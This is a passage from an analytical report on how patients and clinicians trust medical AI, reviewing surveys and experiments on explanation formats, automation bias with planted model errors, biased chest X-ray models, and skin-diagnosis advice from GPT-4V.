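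In their written comments, participants worried that a suggested diagnosis would sway the doctor. Many wanted the doctor to reach a view alone and then consult the AI as a second opinion. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested this by varying when the doctor looked at the AI's output.

| What the AI gave the doctor | When the doctor looked at it | Trust in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
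| Nothing | | 5.17 |
| Highlighted features | Together with the images | 5.51 |
| Highlighted features | After an independent assessment | 5.54 |
| A suggested diagnosis | Together with the images | 4.87 |
| A suggested diagnosis | After an independent assessment | 5.35 |

When the doctor saw everything at once, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor judged first, the difference shrank to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Highlighting also led to more trust than no AI, but not in the first experiment, so this benefit is less certain.

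These effects are modest. The participants were about 25 years old on average, around 70 percent were women, and most were studying part-time alongside a job. Few of them are likely to have glaucoma. Every imagined visit also ended with a worrying result, which may be why participants would follow the advice regardless, since people who distrust a diagnosis may still accept treatment to be safe. They might react differently if a doctor using AI told them that nothing was wrong.

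Even so, it is sensible for patients to prefer that the doctor judge first. An independent first opinion protects against overreliance, and most of the physicians interviewed about legal risk said they would look at the AI last anyway. Judging first takes more time, though, and saving time is a major reason for buying these systems. Patients also can't tell that the doctor judged first unless the doctor mentions it. Schaffernak excluded 108 of the 850 people who answered the second survey because they could not correctly say whether the doctor had judged first, although including them hardly changed the results. Those people had just read a description of the visit, so a real patient who is ill and anxious could easily miss it too.

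### Comfort and the final say

Large surveys differ widely on how the public feels about medical AI, mostly because their questions differ. In a Gallup survey from November 2026, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, as long as a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). In a Pew Research Center survey published two weeks earlier, 60 percent would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care*, 2026). Pew's figures come from a nationally representative panel of randomly selected adults (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*). Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026, *Your doctor may already be using AI*) found that only one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor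 using AI.

The Gallup and Pew results are compatible. Pew's phrase "relies on" sounds like it describes a doctor who defers to AI, while Gallup's wording keeps the doctor in charge. If both figures hold for the same population, more than a tenth of adults must accept AI decisions that a clinician can override but dislike a clinician relying on AI.

Clinicians underestimate this conditional acceptance. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that only 36 percent of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the patients' own figure. Some of this gap may depend on whether the clinicians had the override in mind when they answered. Yesil also reports that 89 percent of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year and 20 percent had received formal training in it. Training matters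 to patients too, since some of the German participants said their trust depended on the doctor's competence with AI.

Outside the United States, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found more enthusiasm. Of 12,652 patients who answered, 62 percent felt positive about facilities using AI to assist in diagnosis. This was 46 percent among those who said they knew nothing about AI and 80 percent among the 202 who called themselves experts. As in the Spanish survey of professionals, familiarity with AI was associated with trust in it.

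Many patients also want to know when AI is involved in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 percent of US adults say it is extremely or very important that a provider tells them. *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026), another account of Pew's findings, reports that 53 percent feel they have little or no control over AI's use in their care. Disclosure is easier to provide than explanation, because a doctor can do it in one sentence. But these respondents did not have to give anything up for disclosure, and the juries suggest that support falls when people have to.

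The British public also attaches conditions to medical AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, reported on public views of AI in health care in 2026. People wanted guaranteed human oversight and equitable care as well as faster diagnosis, according to Yesil (2026), in *Why patients do not trust medical AI yet*. Yesil adds that the rules on liability are unclear, so if an algorithm gets a diagnosis wrong, the developer, the hospital or the doctor who signed off on it could be responsible. Giving a clinician the final say reassures patients partly because it seems to settle who is responsible, but it may not do so legally.

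### Patients on their own

In most of the surveys and experiments, a doctor stands between the model and the patient. People who ask a chatbot at home don't have that protection, and the best evidence of what they want comes from studying how they use it. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients with various conditions for four weeks, using diaries of their LLM use and then in-depth interviews.

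They used the models for four things: to get help with decisions about their care, including how to negotiate them with clinicians; to prepare for conversations with doctors; to look for emotional support; and to make sense of medical language. The most important use changed over the course of an illness. Ruth, for example, might ask in the first week whether new breathlessness is a reason to call the hospital, in the second what a phrase in her scan report means, and before her follow-up appointment how to bring up stopping the tablets. She might also just want reassurance at three in the morning.

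All of these uses concern the illness and the patient's dealings with the health system, and none concerns how the model reached its answer. Patients may still care about the model's workings, since people seldom ask about something they don't expect to find out. But the pattern is consistent with the juries' findings, and it suggests that most patients would not read a display of the model's internal reasoning.

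Cao and colleagues describe the LLM as a companion that changes the balance of trust and power between patients and clinicians. A patient who arrives with a clear list of questions may get better care. A companion is also easy to trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as patience and a kind tone. The researchers told all participants that the tools supplement professional care, not replace it, so these patients may have been more careful than most people who use a chatbot. Explanations don't reliably protect lay users either. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

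### The patients' list

Patients and members of the public expressed these needs. As with the clinicians' list, the order is not a ranking.

1. An accurate answer, even at the expense of an explanation if they have to choose.
2. A clinician who reviews the answer and can overrule it.
3. A clinician who has formed an independent opinion and understands the tool.
4. To know when AI is involved, and to have some say in it.
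5. A plain account of the illness and treatment, including what else it could be.
6. To know what would change the answer, and what they can do themselves.
7. Attention to their own circumstances.
8. Care that works equally well for different groups of people.
9. Someone who is responsible if the answer is wrong.
10. Help over the whole course of an illness, including with talking to doctors and coping with worry.

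Patients and clinicians both ask for accuracy, attention to the individual patient and clear responsibility. But clinicians want rules on responsibility partly to protect themselves, while patients want someone to answer for mistakes. A rule that protected any doctor who followed the software would satisfy many clinicians but leave patients with only a company to hold responsible.

Only the patients list oversight and disclosure as needs, because clinicians do the overseeing. The two groups also want different things from a second opinion. Most of the intensive care staff in the Australian interviews trusted a tool more when it agreed with them. The German participants wanted the doctor and the AI to reach their views independently, since agreement means little if one has influenced the other.

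Patients asked less often than clinicians for links to guidelines, reasons they could check, or an indication of how far to rely on a particular answer. They had little reason to ask for that indication in the juries and surveys, where someone else was relying on the answers. A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot at home needs it more than a doctor does, because the patient has less medical knowledge and is less able to notice a mistake.

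## Radiologists given three formats of explanation

Clinicians ask for reasons they can compare with their own judgement, and patients want a doctor who can overrule the model. Both requests assume that a doctor who reads a model's reasons can tell good advice from bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience.

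Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a picture quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is normally multiple choice, but the radiologists typed their own diagnoses, and only fully correct ones counted. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: 24 got a short answer, 30 got a differential diagnosis with five conditions ranked by likelihood, and 23 got a chain-of-thought explanation. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

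One case was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and masses in her liver and bones. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The short answer was cancer that had spread from the eye, possibly a melanoma. The chain of thought gave reasons for diagnosing melanoma under six headings. The differential diagnosis left out melanoma and listed metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, an inflammatory condition, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with a sentence or two on each.

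As in this example, the short answer often included a brief reason for the diagnosis. It averaged 63 words, while the other two formats ran to about 200. The experiment therefore compares brief explanations with longer ones.

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
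|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first condition, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation and the second is for wrong diagnoses with a flawed one. In the chain-of-thought format, every wrong diagnosis came with a flawed explanation.

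Only the chain of thought clearly helped, since the intervals for the other two formats include zero. It beat the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3) and the short answer by 7.2 (0.3 to 14.2), so its advantage over the short answer could be close to zero. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they liked, as most of the research on stated needs does, would have missed the difference.

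### Five diagnoses and a false sense of completeness

The result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, because doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options narrows what the reader considers. A radiologist who finds a flaw in a single line of argument can consider any other diagnosis, but one who doubts the first of five listed conditions may just move on to the second. They cite research in which people failed to notice that whole branches were missing from fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. They expect the effect to grow with the number of options.

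GPT-4's lists were well suited to producing this effect. The right diagnosis was first in 13 cases, second in three, and missing in four. The third, fourth and fifth places were never right, so they made the list look thorough without making it more accurate.

However, the experiment did not vary the length of the list, so the explanation remains a guess. Spitzer and colleagues also say that the lists gave no explicit reasoning for each option, but their example gives a reason for all five. The figures for following wrong advice come from different cases in each format. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the differential diagnosis, five with the short answer and four with the chain of thought, and the extra mistakes may have been more convincing. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes alone, but the experiment cannot show how many because nobody answered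 before seeing the advice.

### Where the gain came from

Spitzer and colleagues say the chain of thought succeeded because it helped radiologists better judge whether the advice was correct. In a press release from LMU University Hospital (2026), Boj Friedrich Hoppe, a radiologist on the team, says what matters is whether physicians can follow the reasoning and evaluate the recommendation critically.

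The comparison with the differential diagnosis fits this account, but the one with the short answer does not. Radiologists who read the chain of thought gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time, and those who read the short answer did so 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time. Radiologists were no better at rejecting mistakes when they read about a hundred more words of reasoning.

The difference in accuracy between these two groups seems to come entirely from cases in which the model was right. The 23 radiologists given the chain of thought agreed with a correct diagnosis from the model in about 340 of 460 answers (73.9 percent), compared with about 320 of 480 (66.7 percent) for those given the short answer. These counts are rough reconstructions from the group sizes and published percentages. The 7.2-point gap equals the whole difference in accuracy. About 4.4 points arise because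 the model was right in one more of the 20 cases with the chain of thought, and the other 2.8 because radiologists in that group accepted correct advice slightly more often.

The lead was only one case, and another run might have removed or doubled it, because GPT-4 wrote a single text for each case in each format at a setting that makes its output vary between runs. Asking a model to reason step by step tends to make it more accurate. But newer models reason at length before they answer, whatever they display, so a hospital could have that benefit without showing doctors the reasoning.

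Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's accuracy. They first adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The chain of thought kept its advantage, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those for the short answer. They then kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 77.6 percent without the model, 89.6 percent with the short answer, 95.8 percent with the differential diagnosis and 94.0 percent with the chain of thought.

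Spitzer and colleagues point out that the second analysis excludes the cases where the model's support made the most difference. It also probably includes only cases where the model's advice was right. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the group given the differential diagnosis followed wrong advice so often that it could hardly have scored 95.8 percent if the advice had been wrong in even one of them. If the advice was right in all eight, the analysis shows that the format matters little when the advice is right, but it provides no evidence about how well radiologists catch errors. The first analysis uses all 20 cases, but it treats every wrong diagnosis as equally easy to spot.

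The radiologists' responses to flawed explanations also suggest that they were not checking carefully. They agreed with a correct diagnosis 90.8 percent of the time when the chain of thought behind it was sound and 94.0 percent of the time when it was flawed. Many of them may have recognised the diagnosis themselves and paid little attention to the argument, which is a reasonable way for an expert to work. Agreement did fall with flawed explanations in the other two formats, from 90.1 to 81.2 percent for the short answer and from 87.7 to 75.0 percent for the differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge the separate problem of whether a chain of thought reflects the model's real reasons.

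### The model alone

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that physicians in general medicine who used GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. A radiologist who copied every answer would have outscored the average colleague who thought about them, just as the doctor who always copies the model outscores Amin and Berg.

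This does not mean that hospitals should remove the radiologist. The quiz suits a language model because the text often states what the scans show, and finding that out is most of a radiologist's job. In the melanoma case, the text mentions the mass in the eye socket, the liver masses and the bone lesions. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of these published cases. To check, the researchers gave it the start of each case and asked it to continue, and its continuations were little like the originals. But a model could have learned the answer to a case without being able to reproduce the wording.

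GPT-4 is also out of date. The article dates the experiment to November 2025, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) had reported the same results that March in *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, so it must have taken place earlier. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* tested models on Japan's radiology board examination. Two later versions of GPT-4 ranked below all the others, which are themselves now old. With a stronger model, errors become rarer and radiologists who copy its answers do better on average. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a differential diagnosis may then be suitable after all. But the remaining errors are likely to be harder to notice, and the experiment provides little evidence about those because it includes only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format.

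### Errors planted on purpose

A better test of whether doctors catch errors gives two groups the same cases, with sound advice for one group and wrong advice for the other. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes such a trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

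Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

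These averages understate the effect of an error because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If the groups did equally well on those three cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. On that assumption, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in more than half of the flawed cases, so they caught or ignored many of the errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

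The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also did not compare explanations. But these physicians had training, time and other sources, and could have ignored the model. Half of the cases they saw contained a serious error, a much higher rate than a good model's, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a doctor who sees one error in 50 answers.

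*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The wrong suggestions reduced accuracy much more than GPT-4's wrong short answers seem to have done. Perhaps the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment trusted the model less because they had no such introduction to it.

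### Persuasive reasons and outside signals

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (August 2026) reports more direct evidence on the effect of rationale quality, from a study in Seoul by Jiyoung Song and colleagues. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's suggestions and rationales. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by a factor of 1.71. If readers would otherwise have accepted 40 percent of incorrect suggestions, they would accept about 53 percent with better rationales.

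In one case, a woman of 50 had a lump on the front of her chest. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, and gave a rationale that scored four out of five for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, possibly because readers need independent knowledge to see what a good argument has left out. This is a concern for the many clinicians who ask these systems about fields other than their own.

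So a good explanation makes advice more persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong, and a doctor may need some other sign of when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such signs with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

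This comes close to meeting the second need on the clinicians' list, a sign of how far to rely on a particular answer. The physicians saw both signals together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light seem more useful than it is. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers themselves, so there was no reason to expect the same mistakes from other models. When a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because a case is unusual or the description is misleading, other models may well make the same one, and the light would be green even though the answer was wrong.

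## Skin diagnosis by lay people and family doctors

An explanation can also show a doctor that a model used the wrong evidence. If Ruth's doctor learned that the use of a portable X-ray machine had made the program favour embolism, she would have a good reason to ignore its suggestion. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice such warnings.

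### Heat maps from a biased model

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they judged the first two cases without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

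The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not prevent the loss. On one X-ray, the heat map for the age-based model highlighted areas outside the lungs that show age, such as low-density bone. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

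That heat map showed fairly accurately what the model had used. To benefit from it, a clinician had to notice the colour on the bones, realise that bones show age, and conclude that the model was treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A faithful explanation may therefore be useless if its meaning isn't obvious.

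Heat maps also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 percent, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written reasons from a language model with patches of colour and other displays in two online experiments on skin disease. Written reasons might seem better because a sentence is easier to understand than a patch of colour. *Nature Medicine* published the final article in August 2026.

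### Melanoma or mole

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They began with a short lesson on the warning signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and change over time. Each person judged 12 images, half of them melanomas and half of them on dark skin. An image classifier that Xu and colleagues had trained for this task gave a prediction for each image. The researchers chose the images so that everyone saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, close to the classifier's real accuracy.

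They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The plain display gave the prediction and the classifier's confidence. Each of the others added a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, or a few written reasons from a language model. About half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward, and the rest saw the advice from the start.

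Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent after they saw it, still below the classifier's 83.3 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from moles that people had at first mistaken for cancer. The share of moles they identified correctly rose by 11.1 percentage points, while the share of melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

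The type of display mainly affected how closely people followed the classifier. The table shows the change in accuracy after the advice, in percentage points.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures are from the preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published article in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which repeats the two largest figures as about 13 and 21 percent.

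The written reasons did not help significantly more than the plain prediction when the AI was right, or hurt significantly more when it was wrong. But the gap between the two situations was significantly wider with written reasons, at 34.5 points compared with 23.2 for the plain prediction, a difference of 11.3 points (1.0 to 21.6). This is some evidence that the text made people follow the classifier more closely, but it is not strong, because the researchers compared three displays with the plain one and only this one differed significantly.

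Following more closely is a good thing if the classifier is good enough. Suppose it is right in a proportion $p$ of cases and people respond as they did in this experiment. The average change in accuracy is then

$$13.4p - 21.1(1-p) \text{ with written reasons, and } 8.6p - 14.6(1-p) \text{ with the plain prediction.}$$

With a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time, the written reasons add 10.0 points and the plain prediction adds 6.3. At 50 percent, they lower scores by 3.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. The written reasons do better than the plain prediction when the classifier is right more than about 58 percent of the time, but both displays lower scores below about 60 percent. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the team, says in Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurt people more than a right one helped them,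 and that they did better overall only because the model was very good.

This calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal, which no doctor would do. A person at home also doesn't know $p$ for their own mole. It may be much lower than average, since Xu and colleagues found that the AI performed poorly with unusual symptoms and unexpected image features. Melanomas were also far more common in the experiment than among the moles people worry about in real life.

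### Reasons for someone else's answer

A classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the reasons for them. Xu and colleagues sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to "explain to a lay person the reason for this diagnosis". They told it to keep to the list of warning signs, skip any it could not see, and mention only those it was certain of.

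GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so it could not report the classifier's reasons for a prediction. The writer of Hou and Wang's popular rationales had the same limitation. The heat maps came from the classifier itself, but people followed them less.

The instructions also prevented a balanced account, because they did not prompt GPT-4V to list signs against the diagnosis. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match and that its colour and border were suspicious. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. Its usual error was to apply a real criterion to a feature that was faint or only partly present, which someone who had just learned the criteria would find hard to catch.

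Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people given written reasons gained about 9 to 12 points more than those given heat maps or sets of similar images. Poor text was therefore more persuasive than poor images. Zewe adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, so people could not rely on their own confidence to judge whether they were right.

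Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, and that they used GPT-4V's first output. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided reasons can mislead lay people, but not that a language model asked to give the evidence for and against would mislead them as much. An ordinary chatbot also chooses the diagnosis itself, and people can ask it follow-up questions. These could help them probe a doubtful answer, but the chatbot could also defend that answer in its replies.

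### Family doctors

The second experiment gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians (family doctors and others who see patients first) with an average of six years' experience. Each looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three ranked diagnoses, with a list of 445 skin diseases to help with spelling. Most images showed one of four conditions that doctors diagnose less well on dark skin: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears by itself), Lyme disease, and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer).

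Before seeing the AI's advice, the physicians put the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time and included it among their three diagnoses 16.1 percent of the time. They did not have the patient's medical history and could not examine the patient. The AI's advice raised these rates by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, respectively. The table shows the gain for each display in percentage points.

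| Display | Right disease first | Right disease among three |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 | 36.9 |

The safest reading is that no explanation clearly helped physicians more than the bare prediction did. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, which is true of the first column, but heat maps did best in the second. In the first column, physicians scored 8.1 points lower with written reasons than with the plain prediction, but the difference is not statistically significant (the interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better).

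Explanations may affect specialists differently. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7 percent when explanations were added, a small but significant gain. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20. Dermatologists know enough to check an explanation against the image, and these explanations were in the style dermatologists use.

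When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy by more than 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they check it against their own knowledge.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians' accuracy was already so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. Suppose half of them answered before seeing the advice, each saw two or three wrong predictions, and they were right on 11.5 percent of those images, the same as their overall accuracy. Then wrong advice could have changed only about 22 right answers in the whole experiment, or five or six for each display. Jabbour's clinicians, who were also trained professionals, started at 73 percent accuracy and lost 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions.

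The physicians' scores also miss some overreliance. Lay people had two options, so anyone who moved towards a wrong prediction moved away from the right answer. A physician who first typed psoriasis and then switched to the AI's wrong answer of Lyme disease was wrong both times, so the score did not change, although the switch could mean the wrong drug for a real patient.

The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right on about 79 percent of the images, but even with its help they put the right disease first only about a third of the time. Their accuracy across three diagnoses rose twice as much as their accuracy on the first, so many of them probably kept their own idea and added the AI's suggestion below it, which is a sensible way to treat a second opinion. Their caution was more justified than they could have known, because the researchers had picked images that made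 the AI look good. On the full set of test images, the classifier for the four main conditions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each condition) of only 47.8 percent.

Written reasons did seem to help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was near zero (0.08) without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. The benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made the match worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians are wary of text from a language model and so think harder about it. If the result holds up, written reasons could help doctors recognize their shaky diagnoses and refer those patients to a specialist. But the correlation shows only that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, and a group with a high correlation could still be far too confident on average.

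Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same task, for comparison. They called a participant "deferential" if every right answer came on an image where the AI was also right. The proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. However, people can also count as deferential because they know too little. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5 percent of the time, would have about a 78 percent chance of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. Students know less about skin disease, so this would happen to them more often. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had done worse before they saw any advice, which among lay people was 65.8 percent compared with 72.5 percent for the others.

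The online recruitment may have let in some people who were careless or not physicians. The statistical tables for the physicians include an under-18 category, so at least one participant seems to have given that age.

### Skin tone

The researchers trained their classifiers to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. Before the advice, lay people were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin, and after it the gap was 1.7 points. Among physicians, the gap went from 4.6 to 2.9 points. Xu and colleagues present this as a reduction in disparity, but the change was not statistically significant in either group. They also cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI that was right only 47 percent of the time widened the gap among primary care physicians. Equal care for different groups, one of the needs on the patients' list, seems to depend more on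 the model's accuracy than on how its output is explained.

### Seeing the advice first

In both experiments, everyone judged each image twice. People who saw the AI's advice from the start gave their second answer after the researchers had hidden it. They were more accurate on the first attempt than people who judged before seeing the advice, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the second. On that second attempt, lay people who had judged first were 0.5 points more accurate (−1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who had judged first were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0).

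The order may have affected how many people were deferential. Among lay people, the proportion was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first. Among physicians who read the written reasons, it was 19.0 points higher, or 12.1 after adjustment for differences between the participants (−4.4 to 28.6). None of these differences was statistically significant, and all depend on the flawed measure of deference.

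Xu and colleagues nevertheless call this "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI also reports that clinicians who saw the AI's advice first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. The preprint's figures support only the weaker claim that seeing the advice first might increase deference and does not clearly improve or worsen the final diagnosis. Doctors still have good reasons to judge first. Patients prefer it, and a doctor who writes down a diagnosis beforehand can later see whether the AI changed it.

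Judging first did not protect the lay people, though. The loss of 21.1 points occurred among those who had answered before seeing the advice, since only they had an unaided answer for comparison. Someone who knows little about skin disease, thinks a mole is harmless, and then reads three fluent reasons why it is cancer has no good way to decide which view is better.

### Safer displays

Xu and colleagues recommend different displays for different users. For the public, they suggest showing how uncertain the AI is about each case, presenting its answer as preliminary information that a professional must confirm, and preferring similar images to written arguments, because images encourage comparison. Their results give only slight support for the last idea. When the AI was wrong, people shown similar images lost 17.0 points and people shown written reasons lost 21.1, but the difference was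 not significant. All three images also had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so they could not show how closely a harmless mole can resemble a melanoma. Showing the nearest examples of both would test comparison more fairly.

For clinicians, they propose a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence, including features that conflict with the diagnosis, when the clinician and the AI disagree. Clinicians would then read more only where it might change something, but this would not help when both make the same mistake. They also suggest that a system could learn which users defer too much and ask them to state their confidence, or arrange a second human opinion when the AI has changed their minds. Zewe describes a related design in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI points out other conditions to consider. Nobody tested these designs in the experiments. The design Zewe describes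 also resembles the differential diagnosis, the format in which radiologists most often repeated the model's mistakes, although those radiologists had not first recorded their own diagnosis.

Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. A stronger version is for the system to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall (2025)* tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. The 125 who saw inaccurate AI predictions made the right treatment decision 55 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the 134 who saw the same cases with those predictions withheld. The difference was not statistically significant.

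Withholding the predictions also led clinicians, at least those who had not used AI in practice before, to leave more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment tested withholding under favorable conditions, because the researchers knew which predictions were inaccurate. A real system has to estimate which predictions to withhold, and it will sometimes show an inaccurate one without a warning.

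## Answers linked to sources

A system that cannot identify its own wrong answers can still make its answers easier to check by linking them to the guideline or journal passages they are based on, which the doctor can read before acting. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians said that checking a chatbot's references made them feel more secure. One used Perplexity, a search engine that answers with an LLM, because it shows its sources.

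### From question to citation

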